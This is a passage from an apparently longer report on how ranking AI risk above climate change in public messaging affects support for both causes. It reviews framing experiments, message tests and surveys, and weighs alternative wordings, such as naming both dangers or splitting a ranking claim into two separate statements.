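The closest experimental evidence on ranking comes from the pandemic. Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change*, randomly assigned some participants to read an opinion article and others nothing. The article argued that climate change would "have to take a back seat" while the economy recovered. Reading it reduced support for measures to limit warming. A second experiment repeated the test and added a version with a rebuttal, which warned that writers of such articles may have a hidden agenda and may present a false choice between two goals.

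So a short text that puts climate change second can reduce support for addressing it. But this one also included a call to postpone action, which Jack Hopkins and The Spectator Australia's writer, for instance, did not make. The result therefore applies best to people who say climate change can wait.

Losing support is also different from losing credibility. In an online experiment on the order of survey questions, asking about the economy first did not affect whether people believed that humans are changing the climate. It did affect how much priority they gave to urgent action, which people without a positive view of the economy became less likely to favour. Comparing climate change with another issue may therefore change the priority people give it without changing their belief in it.

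A competing crisis doesn't always have this effect. Rinscheid and Koos, in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, surveyed 5,438 people in Germany in 2022 and found that the economic consequences of Russia's war in Ukraine did not make them less willing to change their own behaviour for the climate. The results may differ because people who are only reminded of another problem can still decide which matters more, whereas Ecker and colleagues' article ranked the problems for them. The experiments also differed in country and in what they measured, so this explanation needs its own test.

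All three studies compared climate change with an economic problem rather than another possible catastrophe. There appears to be no experiment in which people read that AI is the greater danger and then rated both dangers or divided a donation between them. Researchers could easily run one by giving one group a warning about AI, a second group the same warning plus a sentence ranking AI above climate change, and a third group the same warning plus a sentence naming both dangers. They could then compare how strongly each group believed in each danger and how much it donated to address each.

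The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about AI only with one another, so it did not test the effect of ranking AI risk against climate change. In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, and so saw each message about three times. Jobs and children ranked highest overall, and existential risk ranked last.

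None of the 18 messages was about climate change, so the test can't show what happens when a speaker ranks AI above it. It also can't show that warnings of extinction fail, because a forced choice reveals only the order of the messages, and the least compelling of six themes may still persuade people. Some audiences find the warning very persuasive, or arrive already convinced. Cymposium reports that at a talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median audience member put the chance of extinction from AI at 70 per cent.

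In June 2025, respondents to the five-country survey from which the team drew its segments ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the problems that mattered most. A speaker who put AI above climate change was therefore asking most listeners to reverse their priorities before they had heard anything about AI. The survey predates the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed the answers. The World Guardians would be a particularly bad audience for a ranking, since they already want what AI safety campaigners want, partly because they care about the climate. They expect AI to make climate change worse, and 60 per cent of them said that there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

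### Wordings that name both dangers

An opinion article in The Jakarta Post paraphrases António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as naming three existential threats to humanity at the General Assembly in September 2026: climate change, unchecked AI and growing income inequality. Such a list avoids offending supporters of any cause on it, and lets listeners care about one threat without ranking another lower. The article's writer, a political risk analyst, wanted more of this approach and less "zero-sum thinking", and found it at that week's climate events in New York, where speakers discussed both AI's emissions and its possible uses in cutting them.

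Listing inequality as an existential threat makes "existential" mean little more than "very serious", because inequality can ruin lives and destabilise governments but hardly anyone expects it to end humanity. Long lists of threats may also tire people. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* responded to Coxon with the joke that AI "needs to get in line" behind nuclear weapons, floods and rising seas, which only works because readers are already familiar with such lists. No experiment has shown that this kind of fatigue lowers belief in the threats.

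Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said that countries had been too slow to coordinate on warming and must not repeat that delay with AI, and he suggested starting with a body like the IPCC. The comparison treats the climate movement as a model, which gives its supporters a reason to feel respected. It works badly on people who already think governments take climate change too seriously, and it leaves "seriously" undefined. If it means equal spending, AI safety would need hundreds of billions of dollars.

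Chatonsky makes a more exact comparison. He calls AI and climate change "two civilisation-scale risks" and says that the world is taking only one of them seriously, which ranks the responses rather than the sizes of the dangers. A reader can check that claim by comparing the institutions, laws and money devoted to each risk, without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Most ranking claims can also be split in two. The headline in The Spectator Australia was "AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind". Using only figures from the article beneath it, an editor could have written:

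1. AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and half the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance at 5 per cent or more.
2. Climate change is a grave danger that humanity will survive, and the World Health Organization expects it to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year.

These statements are duller than the headline, and fewer people would have clicked on them. The headline was meant to show a reader with one vote or one donation which danger to put first, and these statements no longer do that. Few readers would work out the order from the numbers, although they could.

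In return, each claim depends only on its own evidence. If the survey proved unreliable, the second claim would be unaffected, and a climate scientist who thinks warming could end civilisation can dispute the second claim without disputing the first. The split also makes it easier to notice that the 5 per cent figure has no time period. Careless quotation is less likely to distort the separate claims. Outlets misrepresented Hinton when they dropped his hedges, but an outlet that printed only one of these sentences would still convey something the writer meant. The split would not make either claim harder for Trump to dismiss.

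An editor could restore the advice by adding a third sentence, saying that AI risk is more neglected than climate change, so an extra researcher may achieve more there. This sentence would give Prideaux no reason to think anyone has called her life's work a distraction.
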